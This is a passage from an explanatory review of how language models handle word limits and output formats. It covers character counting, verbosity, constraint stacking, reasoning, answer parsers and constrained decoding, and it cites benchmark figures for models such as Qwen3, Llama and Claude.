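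Gurnee and colleagues confirmed the account by altering these internal values and observing the effect on line breaks. They also found "visual illusions", character sequences that disrupt the count.

*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) tested whether a model needs this kind of count, and whether training can improve it. Deleting the part of the model's internal activity that holds the character count raised the average line-break error from 7.6 to 22.5 characters on lines of 150 characters. In a separate comparison, the untrained model's average error was 13.5 characters. Training on the line-breaking task cut this to 4.6, and training the internal count to follow an ideal curve cut it to 7.3.

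However, training on the task hardly changed the shape of the count. Its R² against the ideal curve was 0.69 before training and 0.73 after, where 1 would be a perfect match. The untrained model therefore seems to have already had a usable count but used it poorly. Part of its error came from breaking some lines 40 to 100 characters too early.

These findings show that a language model can learn to count without a component built for counting, but not that it keeps a similar count of words. The count for a line restarts every hundred characters or so, whereas a word limit covers the whole answer. Base training also includes a lot of wrapped text, and probably much less text paired with an accurate word count.

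### Stopping in time

Even with an accurate count, a model has to end its answer at the right point. The sentence targets in Xiao and colleagues' experiment come close to testing this step alone. The counter reported the number of sentences after each one, so the model only had to stop when that number matched the target. These are the shares of answers with exactly the requested number of sentences, for targets from 5 to 30:

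| Model | Summaries, counter (%) | With example (%) | Biographies, counter (%) | With example (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 47.8 | 58.4 | 81.7 | 82.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 79.5 | 94.8 | 97.9 | 98.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.1 | 82.1 | 80.2 | 92.5 |

Here the smaller Qwen model did worse in every column, even with an example. This is the clearest sign in these experiments that a small model fails more often at a particular step. But it comes from only one pair of models, and Llama 3.1 8B did no better than Qwen3 4B on biographies with the counter alone.

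A prompt can make stopping easier by having the model write the count itself. *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs* (2025) uses a countdown. For a 50-word answer, the model writes the number 50 and a word, then 49 and the next word, and ends at zero. The rationale is that a model does a fixed amount of computation for each token and cannot reliably track a long count internally, but it can read the last number it wrote and subtract one. The numbers then have to be removed from the answer. *Plan-and-Write* (2025) has the model count words as it drafts and revise the text in a second phase. It reports more accurate lengths than plain instructions produce.

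Zhang and colleagues found that some models given very long length targets ended the answer early or refused the task. This became much more common when the target was above 4,096 words. At 8,192 words, it happened in more than 10% of answers on average. A base model also refused, so preference tuning cannot be the only cause.

### Habits that override the instruction

A model may break even instructions that need no counting, because they go against its usual way of writing. *Inverse IFEval* collects 1,012 such prompts, half in English and half in Chinese. Their instructions reverse conventions found in the example answers used for SFT. One prompt asks for ten pieces of fitness advice without a list or separate paragraphs, and another asks for database code without comments.

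Two of the eight categories concern the form of an answer. The others include deliberately wrong answers and questions with a hidden mistake, which have less to do with length or format. A judge model scored the answers, and its verdicts matched those of human experts 98% of the time. The table gives the English scores for the Qwen3 models.

| Model | All categories | Unusual formatting | Code without comments |
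|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B Instruct | 30.4 | 16.0 | 76.4 |
| Qwen3 30B Thinking | 49.2 | 31.3 | 75.6 |
| Qwen3 235B Instruct | 40.3 | 21.7 | 85.4 |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | 54.2 | 57.9 | 79.7 |

When asked, the Instruct models usually left out comments but seldom avoided lists and paragraphs. They were probably able to avoid them, since plain prose is no harder to write than a list. The 235B Instruct model ranked fifth on ordinary IFEval but fifteenth on this test, so a good IFEval score does not show that a model can depart from its habits.

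The Thinking models, which reason before answering, did much better on unusual formatting. They were trained separately, so the reasoning may not account for all of the difference. The formatting category has only 41 English prompts, so the margin of error is up to about 15 points.

*Inverse IFEval* attributes these habits to SFT, but it did not test models before and after any stage of training. The results therefore cannot show how much preference tuning contributed. Larger Qwen3 models scored higher, but all the open models had at least 30 billion parameters, so it is unknown whether the habits are stronger in small models.

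Padding also persists despite instructions. The YapBench study by Borisov and colleagues measured padding when the prompt said nothing about length. In *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024) instead told 14 models to answer "as concisely as possible" and to use a single phrase if they could. Every question had a reference answer of one to three tokens, and any reply longer than three tokens counted as verbose.

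All 14 models wrote verbose replies. Some replies repeated the question, some listed several possible answers, and others were vague or added details or formatting. The researchers call this "verbosity compensation" and compare it to how people hesitate when unsure.

Llama 3 gave verbose replies 32% of the time at 8 billion parameters and 14% at 70 billion. Much of this gap comes from one dataset of questions about research papers, where the rates were 68% and 14%. The rates on the other four datasets averaged 23% and 14%. Gemma 2 was no less verbose at the larger size. Its rate was 37% at 9 billion parameters, and the paper's accuracy figures imply about 38% at 27 billion.

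Verbose replies were also less accurate. On average, they contained 12 percentage points less of the reference answer than concise ones, even though a longer reply has more chances to include it. Model uncertainty was higher for longer replies, whether measured by the probabilities models assigned to their own words or by how much repeated answers to the same question differed.

Zhang, Das and Zhang suggest how uncertainty could produce padding. When a model is sure, one informative token, such as the start of a name, is far more likely than the rest. When it is unsure, the probabilities are more even, and a safe opening, such as a repetition of the question, may become the most likely continuation. That opening rarely makes a complete sentence, so the model has to continue.

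If the same thing happens with the shop's reviews, the model will be most likely to add an explanation when it labels the reviews that are hardest to classify. But the evidence is only a correlation, and a difficult question could both make a model less certain and seem to call for more explanation.

The same researchers tested concise step-by-step reasoning by asking Gemma 2 9B and GPT-3.5 Turbo to keep each step under ten tokens. Judging from the accuracy figures, 21% to 51% of the answers, depending on the model and dataset, had at least one step over the limit. These answers were again less accurate. The two models come from different developers, so the test can't isolate the effect of model size.

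### More constraints, harder questions and longer inputs

MathIF has 140 problems with one constraint, 140 with two and 140 with three, so it can show how compliance changes as constraints are added. The table compares how often Qwen3 models met a single constraint with how often they met all three. The last column gives the expected rate of meeting all three if a model's failures on them were independent.

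| Qwen3 model | One constraint (%) | Each of three (%) | All three (%) | All three, expected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 48.6 | 53.8 | 12.1 | 15.6 |
| 1.7B | 42.1 | 62.1 | 25.7 | 24.0 |
| 4B | 53.6 | 72.9 | 40.0 | 38.7 |
| 8B | 51.4 | 66.0 | 30.7 | 28.7 |
| 14B | 63.6 | 76.9 | 47.9 | 45.5 |
| 32B | 61.4 | 69.5 | 35.0 | 33.6 |

Every model met all three constraints less often than it met one, and the smallest model had by far the largest drop. But the observed rates are within 4 points of the expected rates at every size. Three constraints gave the models more chances to fail without making each constraint harder to meet. Fu and colleagues suggest that extra constraints may even help a model follow each one, since the individual rates are higher in the groups of three. A simpler explanation for the higher rates is that the mix of constraints differs between the groups.

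Three constraints may be too few to overload a model. Models did show signs of overload on the much longer documents in the LIFT test, especially GPT-5 nano.

Question difficulty had a stronger effect. On primary-school problems, Qwen3 met all of a prompt's constraints 37% of the time at 0.6 billion parameters and 73% at 32 billion. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the figures were 13% and 18%. No Qwen3 model exceeded 22% on the AIME problems, so the larger models lost nearly all their advantage. Small models may therefore look much less obedient than large ones when tested on easy questions, but not when tested on very hard ones.

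Long inputs also make length instructions harder to follow. Zhang and colleagues asked models to continue the same source texts to a set length, with the texts cut to under 1,000 words, cut to between 1,000 and 5,000 words, or left longer. Scores fell markedly with longer inputs for 21 of the 26 models. The largest drop, 13.6 points, was in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with extra training for writing long texts. That training evidently did not prepare it to follow a length instruction when the source was long.

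### Reasoning before answering

Studies have produced conflicting results on whether reasoning makes models more obedient. The table compares some of these results. The IFEval figures are percentages of prompts, and the LIFEBench figures are scores for exact lengths.

| Model | What changed | Test | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Further training | IFEval | 90.4 | 78.7 |
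| Qwen2.5 32B | Further training | IFEval | 81.0 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | Reasoning switched on | IFEval | 62.5 | 59.0 |
| Qwen3 14B | Reasoning switched on | IFEval | 76.5 | 76.0 |
| Hunyuan 4B | Reasoning switched on | IFEval | 61.4 | 64.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | Reasoning switched on | LIFEBench | 57.6 | 57.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Reasoning switched on | LIFEBench | 55.4 | 61.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Thinking version | LIFEBench | 48.4 | 44.0 |

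The two largest drops, both from Fu and colleagues, compare a chat model with a version that had further training on worked reasoning. That training changed the model's parameters and may have erased much of its earlier training in following instructions. Switching reasoning on does not change the parameters. It lowered IFEval scores by 0.6 to 3.5 points in the five Qwen3 models, left one Hunyuan model's score unchanged and raised the other three by up to 3.3 points. Most of the decline in Fu and colleagues' two comparisons therefore probably comes from the further training rather than from reasoning itself.

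Long reasoning may itself reduce compliance. Fu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems with different caps on response length. The model met all constraints on 19.0% of MathIF prompts when trained with a 1,000-token cap, and on 14.3% with an 8,000-token cap. The difference is about as large as the margin of error, but compliance also fell when they forced a model to keep reasoning after it had tried to finish.

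In Qwen3, larger changes in opposite directions also cancel out, so the average changes are small. With reasoning on, the 1.7-billion-parameter model passed 8.3% of prompts that it had failed without reasoning, and failed 11.8% that it had passed. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the figures were 4.8% and 5.4%. Reasoning thus affected the smallest model less predictably, although the 32-billion-parameter model's results changed slightly more often than the 14-billion-parameter model's.

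The effect of reasoning depended largely on the kind of constraint. Compliance with planning constraints rose, while compliance with exact-form constraints, such as ending with a set phrase, fell by 8.5 points. Part of this fall came from changes in the length of the final answer, since longer answers leave more room for mistakes. When *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* compared only pairs of answers with similar lengths, the fall shrank to about 2 points. Reasoning could therefore look helpful on a test made up mostly of word counts and harmful on a test of exact wording.

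That helps explain why a reasoning model, o3-mini, came first on LIFEBench's exact lengths. Zhang and colleagues examined Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning and found that it drafted an answer, counted the words and revised it. This helped somewhat with a 16-word target but failed with long ones. Reasoning does not guarantee accuracy even on this test, since DeepSeek-R1 scored 47.7, below the 54.3 of DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason first. Reasoning can also make upper limits harder to keep. With reasoning on, Qwen3's score for upper limits fell from 97.2 to 93.0 at 32 billion parameters and from 95.6 to 89.9 at 235 billion.

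How a model reasons may also matter. In *ImpRIF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on 7,777 examples with different styles of reasoning. In the structured style, the model restated the problem, analysed the constraints, planned the answer and checked it. Replacing the model's original style with this one changed the share of prompts with every requirement met on the researchers' own test from 35.5% to 35.0% at 4 billion parameters, from 35.4% to 35.5% at 8 billion and from 41.8% to 40.5% at 32 billion.

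Yang and colleagues suggest that a fixed template adds noise for a small model. Their results barely support this, because the changes are within the margin of error and the 32-billion-parameter model had the largest drop. On outside tests, the structured style improved the 4-billion-parameter model's scores, for instance from 63.1% to 67.1% on SysBench, which tests obedience to standing instructions in a conversation. A third style, which worked through the logical dependencies between requirements in order, gave the best results on most tests at all three sizes.

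## Practical consequences for tasks that need short or fixed-format answers

When a program has to read a model's reply, a correct answer in the wrong format can be as useless as a wrong answer. The risk varies considerably by task. Recent small models almost always give a one-word label when asked for one, but they are much less reliable when they have to reason inside a JSON object. In 2025, even leading models often broke formatting rules when they called functions.

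### Failure rates by task

In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) gave four Qwen models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters a task close to the shop's. They prompted the models to give the sentiment of a film review in exactly one word, "Positive" or "Negative", with no explanation or punctuation. Accuracy ranged from 81.6% for Qwen3 1.7B to 94.6% for Qwen3.5 4B. The researchers then repeated the test with software that blocked every other output. Three scores stayed the same and one rose by 0.2 points, so nearly all the models' mistakes had been wrong labels rather than format failures.

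More elaborate formats cause more trouble. In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) asked models to classify texts and give a reason and an answer in separate fields. Across four tasks, at most 1.6% of Llama 3 8B's JSON replies were unreadable, compared with 6% to 32% of its XML replies. Claude 3 Haiku's medical diagnoses were unreadable 87% of the time in YAML and 0.1% of the time in JSON. A developer who can choose the format may gain more by changing it than by changing the model.

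Producing valid JSON is harder when it has to hold the model's reasoning as well as the answer. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Nguyen and colleagues found valid JSON in 28.5% of replies from Qwen3 1.7B, 96.7% from Qwen3 4B, 62.6% from Qwen3 8B and 0.2% from Gemma 2 9B. Besides faulty JSON, some models commonly wrote their reasoning first and added the JSON at the end, while others wrapped correct JSON in code-formatting marks, which one extra line of code can remove.

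In function calling, a developer describes functions to the model, such as one that creates a calendar event. The model replies with a function's name and a value for each parameter, and a program runs the function with those values. *Instruction-Following Evaluation in Function Calling for Large Language Models* (Skripko, 2025) tests whether models obey formatting rules in the parameter descriptions, such as a ban on punctuation in a value. The test, IFEval-FC, has 750 cases, each with one function, one rule and a user's request that does not mention the rule. This table gives compliance in percent, with averages over all 15 kinds of rule in the results.

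| Model | Average | Word count | Value must be valid JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| GigaChat 2 | 22.4 | 0 | 0 |
| GigaChat 2 Max | 42.0 | 18 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 36.3 | 0 | 62 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 66.5 | 94 | 68 |
| GPT-4o | 51.3 | 72 | 40 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 77.7 | 82 | 58 |
| o4-mini, low reasoning | 79.9 | 78 | 0 |

No model scored above 80%. The stronger model in a family usually did better, but not on every rule. Claude 3.5 Haiku obeyed rules about the number of words in capitals 78% of the time, while Opus 4.1 obeyed them 20% of the time. The scores probably overstate how often ordinary function calls fail, because Skripko removed the easiest tasks and rules. The models tested are also now more than a year old.

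The small models that Xiao and colleagues tested missed their length targets by dozens of words on average, so a model asked for a 100-word summary could easily exceed a 100-word limit. Asking for 70 or 80 words leaves some room, and a program can count the words before accepting the summary.

Judge models have to give verdicts that a program can read. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) asked models to reply "True" or "False" to whether an answer was correct. On one set of science questions, Qwen3 14B gave the right verdict 99% of the time and Qwen3 0.6B only 50%. The results do not show how far wrong verdicts or unreadable replies caused the errors. After fine-tuning for the task, the smaller model reached 98%, so its size had not prevented it from doing the job. Letting the judges reason before the verdict did not make them more accurate.

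A word limit also matters when a judge compares two debaters or two critiques. Suppose each debater has 100 words and one writes 200. A judge with a length bias may favour the debater who exceeded the limit, but cutting the longer text at 100 words may remove its conclusion. It is safer to count the words and ask for a shorter version before the judge sees either text.

### Right answers that a parser marks wrong

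Many tests of knowledge or reasoning use a parser, a program that picks the answer out of the model's reply. If the parser is designed to read a reply of "B" and the model writes a paragraph explaining why the answer is B, the parser may mark the answer wrong, and the score will then understate the model's knowledge.

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues measured this effect in 36 chat models with 135 million to 70 billion parameters. The models answered questions from 15 tests and had to end each reply with "Final answer:" followed by the answer. The researchers scored the replies first with a conventional parser and then with a large judge model that read the whole reply. The judge model agreed with human raters 97.5% of the time. The table shows how many points of accuracy each model lost under the parser.

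| Model | Multiple choice | Answers from a passage | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 1B | 0.9 | 23.9 | 11.9 |
| Llama 3 3B | 13.1 | 27.5 | 7.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.3 | 21.0 | 5.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.1 | 18.4 | 30.4 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 20.8 | 13.8 | 10.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | 3.2 | 20.2 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 23.8 | 25.1 | 10.3 |

Both small and large models can thus look much worse than they are. On multiple-choice questions, the parser's scores put Qwen3 32B about 18 places too low among the 36 models. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), a report on a European language model, describes a similar error on the knowledge test MMLU. Its parser ranked Gemma 3 27B above Qwen3 32B, while human raters ranked Qwen3 32B higher.

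Larger models tended to write the final line more reliably. On the tests that required answers from a passage, the parser found no final answer in 29% to 53% of replies from Llama 3 1B and in almost none from Llama 3 70B. However, most of the lost points came from replies where the parser found the line but could not match it to the reference answer. For example, if the reference is "1066", the reply "Final answer: The battle took place in 1066" follows the instruction but may still lose points. On one set of easy science questions, SmolLM2 1.7B wrote the line every time but still lost 79 points.

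Calling in a second model only when the parser finds no answer isn't enough. On multiple-choice questions, that approach raised the share of correctly scored replies from 88.8% to 90.5%, while Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues reached 97.7% by using their own small scoring model on every reply.

Better search patterns can also recover many answers. In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt rescored replies that Llama 3 8B had already given to a puzzle about joining the last letters of four names. The model's score rose from 35% with a strict pattern to 61% with a more flexible set, which accepted small departures such as "AAA R" for "AAAR" or an added colon. IFEval's loose scoring serves a similar purpose.

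Some researchers leave unreadable replies out of the score. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) sends them to a judge model and excludes any that remain unclear. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) also excludes unreadable replies. In a hand-checked sample of 500 replies, its parser failed on 1.3%, and in almost a third of those failures the answer was buried in thousands of tokens. Excluding such replies makes sense in a test of knowledge, but in a test of a model for the shop's program, it would hide the failures that stop the program from working.

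### Chains of calls

Small failure rates add up when a task needs many model calls in a row. If each call complies with probability p and failures are independent, all n calls comply with probability pⁿ. These are the results for 20 calls:

| Compliance per call | All 20 calls comply |
|---|---|
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 98% |

If failures are independent, a model needs to comply on about 99.74% of calls to finish 95% of 20-call chains without a format failure. Real failures often cluster on particular inputs, so some chains will fail several times while others run cleanly. The calculation then underestimates the share of clean chains, but retrying is less likely to fix the failures that do occur.

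### Remedies that need no retraining

| Remedy | What it guarantees | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer prompt | Nothing | The model may ignore it |
| Examples in the prompt | Nothing | The model may copy the wrong feature |
| Stop sequence | No text after a chosen marker | A greeting before the answer |
| Token cap | A maximum length | A sentence or JSON object cut off halfway |
| Checker with retries | No invalid answer gets through | No valid answer may arrive, or a valid one may be wrong |
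| Constrained decoding | Every token fits the format | Wrong content, or an unfinished answer |

A prompt should contain everything a person would need to produce the right format. Kurt found that one prompt in the 2024 study by Tam and colleagues told the model to use "the tool" without naming a tool or mentioning JSON. An example in another prompt had two names, although the real questions had four.

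Good examples can help weaker models a lot. On the letter puzzle, Nguyen and colleagues report that Qwen3 4B's plain-text accuracy rose from 32% with no examples to 60% with one and 76% with four. Qwen3.5 9B, which started at 86%, gained only 2 points. One example did not help Qwen3.5 2B, but four raised its score from 22% to 59%. The researchers attribute such gains mainly to models following the answer pattern more closely, rather than to better reasoning.

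A stop sequence is a chosen piece of text that ends the reply when it appears. If the shop stops at the first line break, it cuts off any explanation below the label. But if the reply has "Thanks for sharing this review!" on the line above the label, the shop keeps that line and loses the label.

A token cap ends the reply after a fixed number of tokens. Since providers usually charge by the token, as Borisov and colleagues note, a cap limits the cost of a wordy model. But the model still starts the same long answer and the software cuts it off, so the user never sees a conclusion that comes last.

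A checker can reject an invalid reply and ask again. JSON Schema's *dottxt case study* points out that this adds cost and delay and may never succeed. If a call complies 95% of the time and one retry succeeds independently at the same rate, compliance rises to 99.75%, and 95% of 20-call chains finish with a valid reply to every call. But if the software always picks the most probable token, an unchanged prompt will normally produce the same failure, so the retry should include the error message or use some randomness.

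A second model can also repair a reply. Tam and colleagues raised scores by giving broken JSON and YAML to Claude 3 Haiku to reformat. In *Metadata Extraction Leveraging Large Language Models* (2025), the second model received the document and the values the first had extracted. The share of correct fields rose from 73.3% to 80.5%. Almost a fifth were still wrong, and a format checker alone would not have found them.

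### How constrained decoding works

Constrained decoding enforces a format while the model is writing. Before each token, the software works out which tokens the format allows and sets the probability of all others to zero. It then scales up the remaining probabilities so they add up to 1.

Suppose the shop asks whether a review complains about the battery, the right answer is "yes", and the format allows only "yes" or "no". The model gives these probabilities to the first token:

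| First token | Normal probability | With constrained decoding |
|---|---|---|
| "Let" (as in "Let me check") | 60% | 0% |
| "no" | 28% | 70% |
| "yes" | 12% | 30% |

The allowed tokens have a total probability of 40%, so the software divides each token's probability by 0.4. Once the model has written "yes" or "no", the software allows only the end token. The program will always receive one of the two words, but in this example it will usually be the wrong one.

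Nguyen and colleagues prove that constrained decoding cannot lower the probability of a correct answer in the required format, as long as the format allows that answer and the prompt and any earlier reasoning stay the same. If Z is the total probability of the allowed tokens at each step, then:

probability with the constraint = normal probability / (Z₁ × Z₂ × …)

No Z is greater than 1, so the probability can only rise or stay the same. In the example, it rises from 12% to 30%.

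However, the proof counts a right answer in the wrong form as wrong. Suppose that five-sixths of the replies beginning "Let me check" would have reached "yes". A person reading the unconstrained replies would then find the right answer 62% of the time (12% plus 50%). In this example, constrained decoding more than doubles the score under a strict parser, but halves it for a lenient reader because the model can't reason before answering.

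The guarantee also holds only if the model finishes its answer. On GSM8K, Qwen3.5 2B produced valid JSON in only 88.4% of replies even with constrained decoding, probably because some replies reached the token cap before the closing bracket. A format can include a maximum text length, but the text may still be cut off mid-sentence. In function calling, the software can enforce only the rules that the developer writes into the formal definition. If the definition specifies only "text" and a punctuation rule appears in the description, the model has to follow that rule unaided.

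### Do format restrictions make models reason worse?

The dispute began with a study by Tam and colleagues. On GSM8K, Llama 3 8B solved 75.1% of problems in free text, 64.7% when asked for JSON and 48.9% when the prompt also specified the fields. Under the same three conditions, Claude 3 Haiku scored 86.5%, 87.0% and 23.4%, while Gemini 1.5 Flash stayed at about 89%. Tam and colleagues concluded that format restrictions harm reasoning, and that stricter ones generally harm it more. On classification tasks, however, forcing models to use JSON often did no harm and sometimes helped.

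Some of the losses have simpler causes. GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer before the reason in all its forced JSON replies to the letter puzzle, so it answered without reasoning first. About 60% of Claude 3 Haiku's JSON replies on GSM8K were unreadable, which could explain most of its drop in score. But unreadable replies cannot explain every loss. Llama 3 8B scored 38 points lower on the letter puzzle in JSON than in free text, although only 0.15% of its JSON replies were unreadable.

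Kurt, who works for a company that develops constrained-decoding software, reran three of the tasks on Llama 3 8B with better prompts. Constrained decoding then raised accuracy from 77% to 78% on GSM8K, from 73% to 77% on the letter puzzle and from 41% to 44% on a task about shuffled objects. The puzzle had only 150 questions, so its gain could be due to chance, but the large losses from the original study did not recur. *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* (2024), an independent reply, agreed that the original study had major flaws but maintained that structured formats can still hurt performance.

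Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. They tested JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX on science questions, mathematics and logic puzzles, and gave credit for a right answer even when its format was wrong. The last two columns show the average change from free text, in points.

| Model | Free text (%) | Format requested | Format enforced |
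|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 42.9 | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 67.7 | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.5 | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 72.7 | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 67.1 | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 61.9 | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 70.8 | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6 | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |

Most of the accuracy loss came from requesting a format in the prompt rather than from enforcing it. Within each open family, the larger model lost slightly less, but Qwen3 32B lost more than SmolLM3 3B. SmolLM3's accuracy had less room to fall because it was already below chance on the science questions in free text. The newer closed models lost no accuracy when the prompt only requested a format, so the loss is not inevitable. GPT-5.4 nano's large drop under enforcement came from formats other than JSON, where it sometimes filled the answer field with a placeholder instead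 of solving the problem.

The scoring method also affects the measured loss. Lee and colleagues first scored the mathematics test with a parser and measured an average loss of 10.1 points. When a judge model scored the same test, the loss was 6.6 points, so the parser had caused about a third of the apparent loss.

Nguyen and colleagues viewed constrained decoding more favourably partly because they counted unreadable answers as wrong. That measure is right for a program that needs the format, but the lenient measure is better for testing whether the model reasons less well. Their results on the letter puzzle also show why small models need room to reason. In the first two columns of scores, the model reasons inside JSON. In the last, it reasons in free text and the software enforces JSON only for the answer.

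| Model | JSON requested (%) | JSON enforced (%) | Free reasoning, then JSON enforced (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0 | 9.8 | 65.2 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 63.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 75.6 | 79.6 | 76.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0 | 2.0 | 71.0 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 23.1 | 88.9 | 92.8 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 90.4 | 93.3 | 95.7 |

Moving the reasoning out of JSON made a large difference to the two smallest models and the older Llama 3 8B, but little to the other three. One likely reason is that formatted replies leave less room for reasoning. In Lee and colleagues' tests, 71% of formatted replies were shorter than the free-text reply to the same question, typically by 162 tokens.

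*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) found that some very small models gave fewer correct answers when software restricted their output to a JSON object containing the answer. For three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters, valid output rose from 61.5% to 100%, but correct answers fell from 19.7% to 11.0%. Qwen2.5 3B lost 15 points in a separate run. SmolLM2 1.7B improved, so not every model this small gets worse.

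Ray's most striking result is harder to interpret. Qwen2.5 1.5B turned 200 meeting requests into calendar entries. With a prompt alone, every entry was valid and 91.5% were correct. With constrained decoding, every entry was still valid but only 48.0% were correct. Nearly all the additional errors were wrong durations, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting. Blocking only invalid entries should have changed nothing, because the model was already writing valid ones. Probably the software imposed a narrower format than the checker required, such as a particular order or spacing, or the prompts differed. The result is a good reason to test whether a constrained system's answers are correct as well as valid, but it is weak evidence that constraints generally halve accuracy.

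The most dependable remedy is to let the model answer freely and format the answer afterwards. When Lee and colleagues did this in two calls, accuracy improved significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened in 2, but the number of tokens roughly doubled. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) describes a version that uses fewer tokens, in which the model reasons freely until it produces a trigger token and the software then enforces the format. Nguyen and colleagues used this method for the last column of their results above.

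### Choosing between a small tuned model and a larger one

For one-word labels and simple data extraction, format failures are rarely a good reason to pay for a larger model, because constrained decoding or training can remove most of them. Wang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model that then followed the constraints it had practised better than a 70-billion-parameter model without that training. Accuracy of content is a better basis for choosing between models. On the film reviews, Qwen3 4B scored 11 points higher than Qwen3 1.7B, although both followed the one-word instruction.

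A developer should test both models with the real prompts and the real parser, and count invalid replies separately from valid but wrong ones. If most failures are invalid replies, the format needs fixing first. If most are valid but wrong, retries and stricter formats will not help, and the task needs more room for reasoning, better training data or a larger model.

Tasks that require higher reliability need larger tests. If a model makes no format errors in 300 calls, its true compliance rate is probably at least 99%. For a 20-call chain that must finish without a format error 95% of the time, the same confidence requires nearly 1,200 error-free test calls. The sample should include long, ambiguous and badly written inputs, since errors may be more common there.

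When a task needs several steps of reasoning, a fair comparison is between a small model that reasons first and formats afterwards and a larger model that does everything in one call. The small model may be cheaper even with the extra tokens. Parameter count is a poor guide to whether a model will keep prose within a word limit. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, Llama 3 8B kept to far more limits than GPT-4 Turbo, but its answers were worse. If a person will edit the text, the model that writes better is usually the better choice, even if it occasionally exceeds the limit. If a program will reject anything over the limit, the developer should choose the model that stays within it, set the target below the real limit and count the words in every answer.
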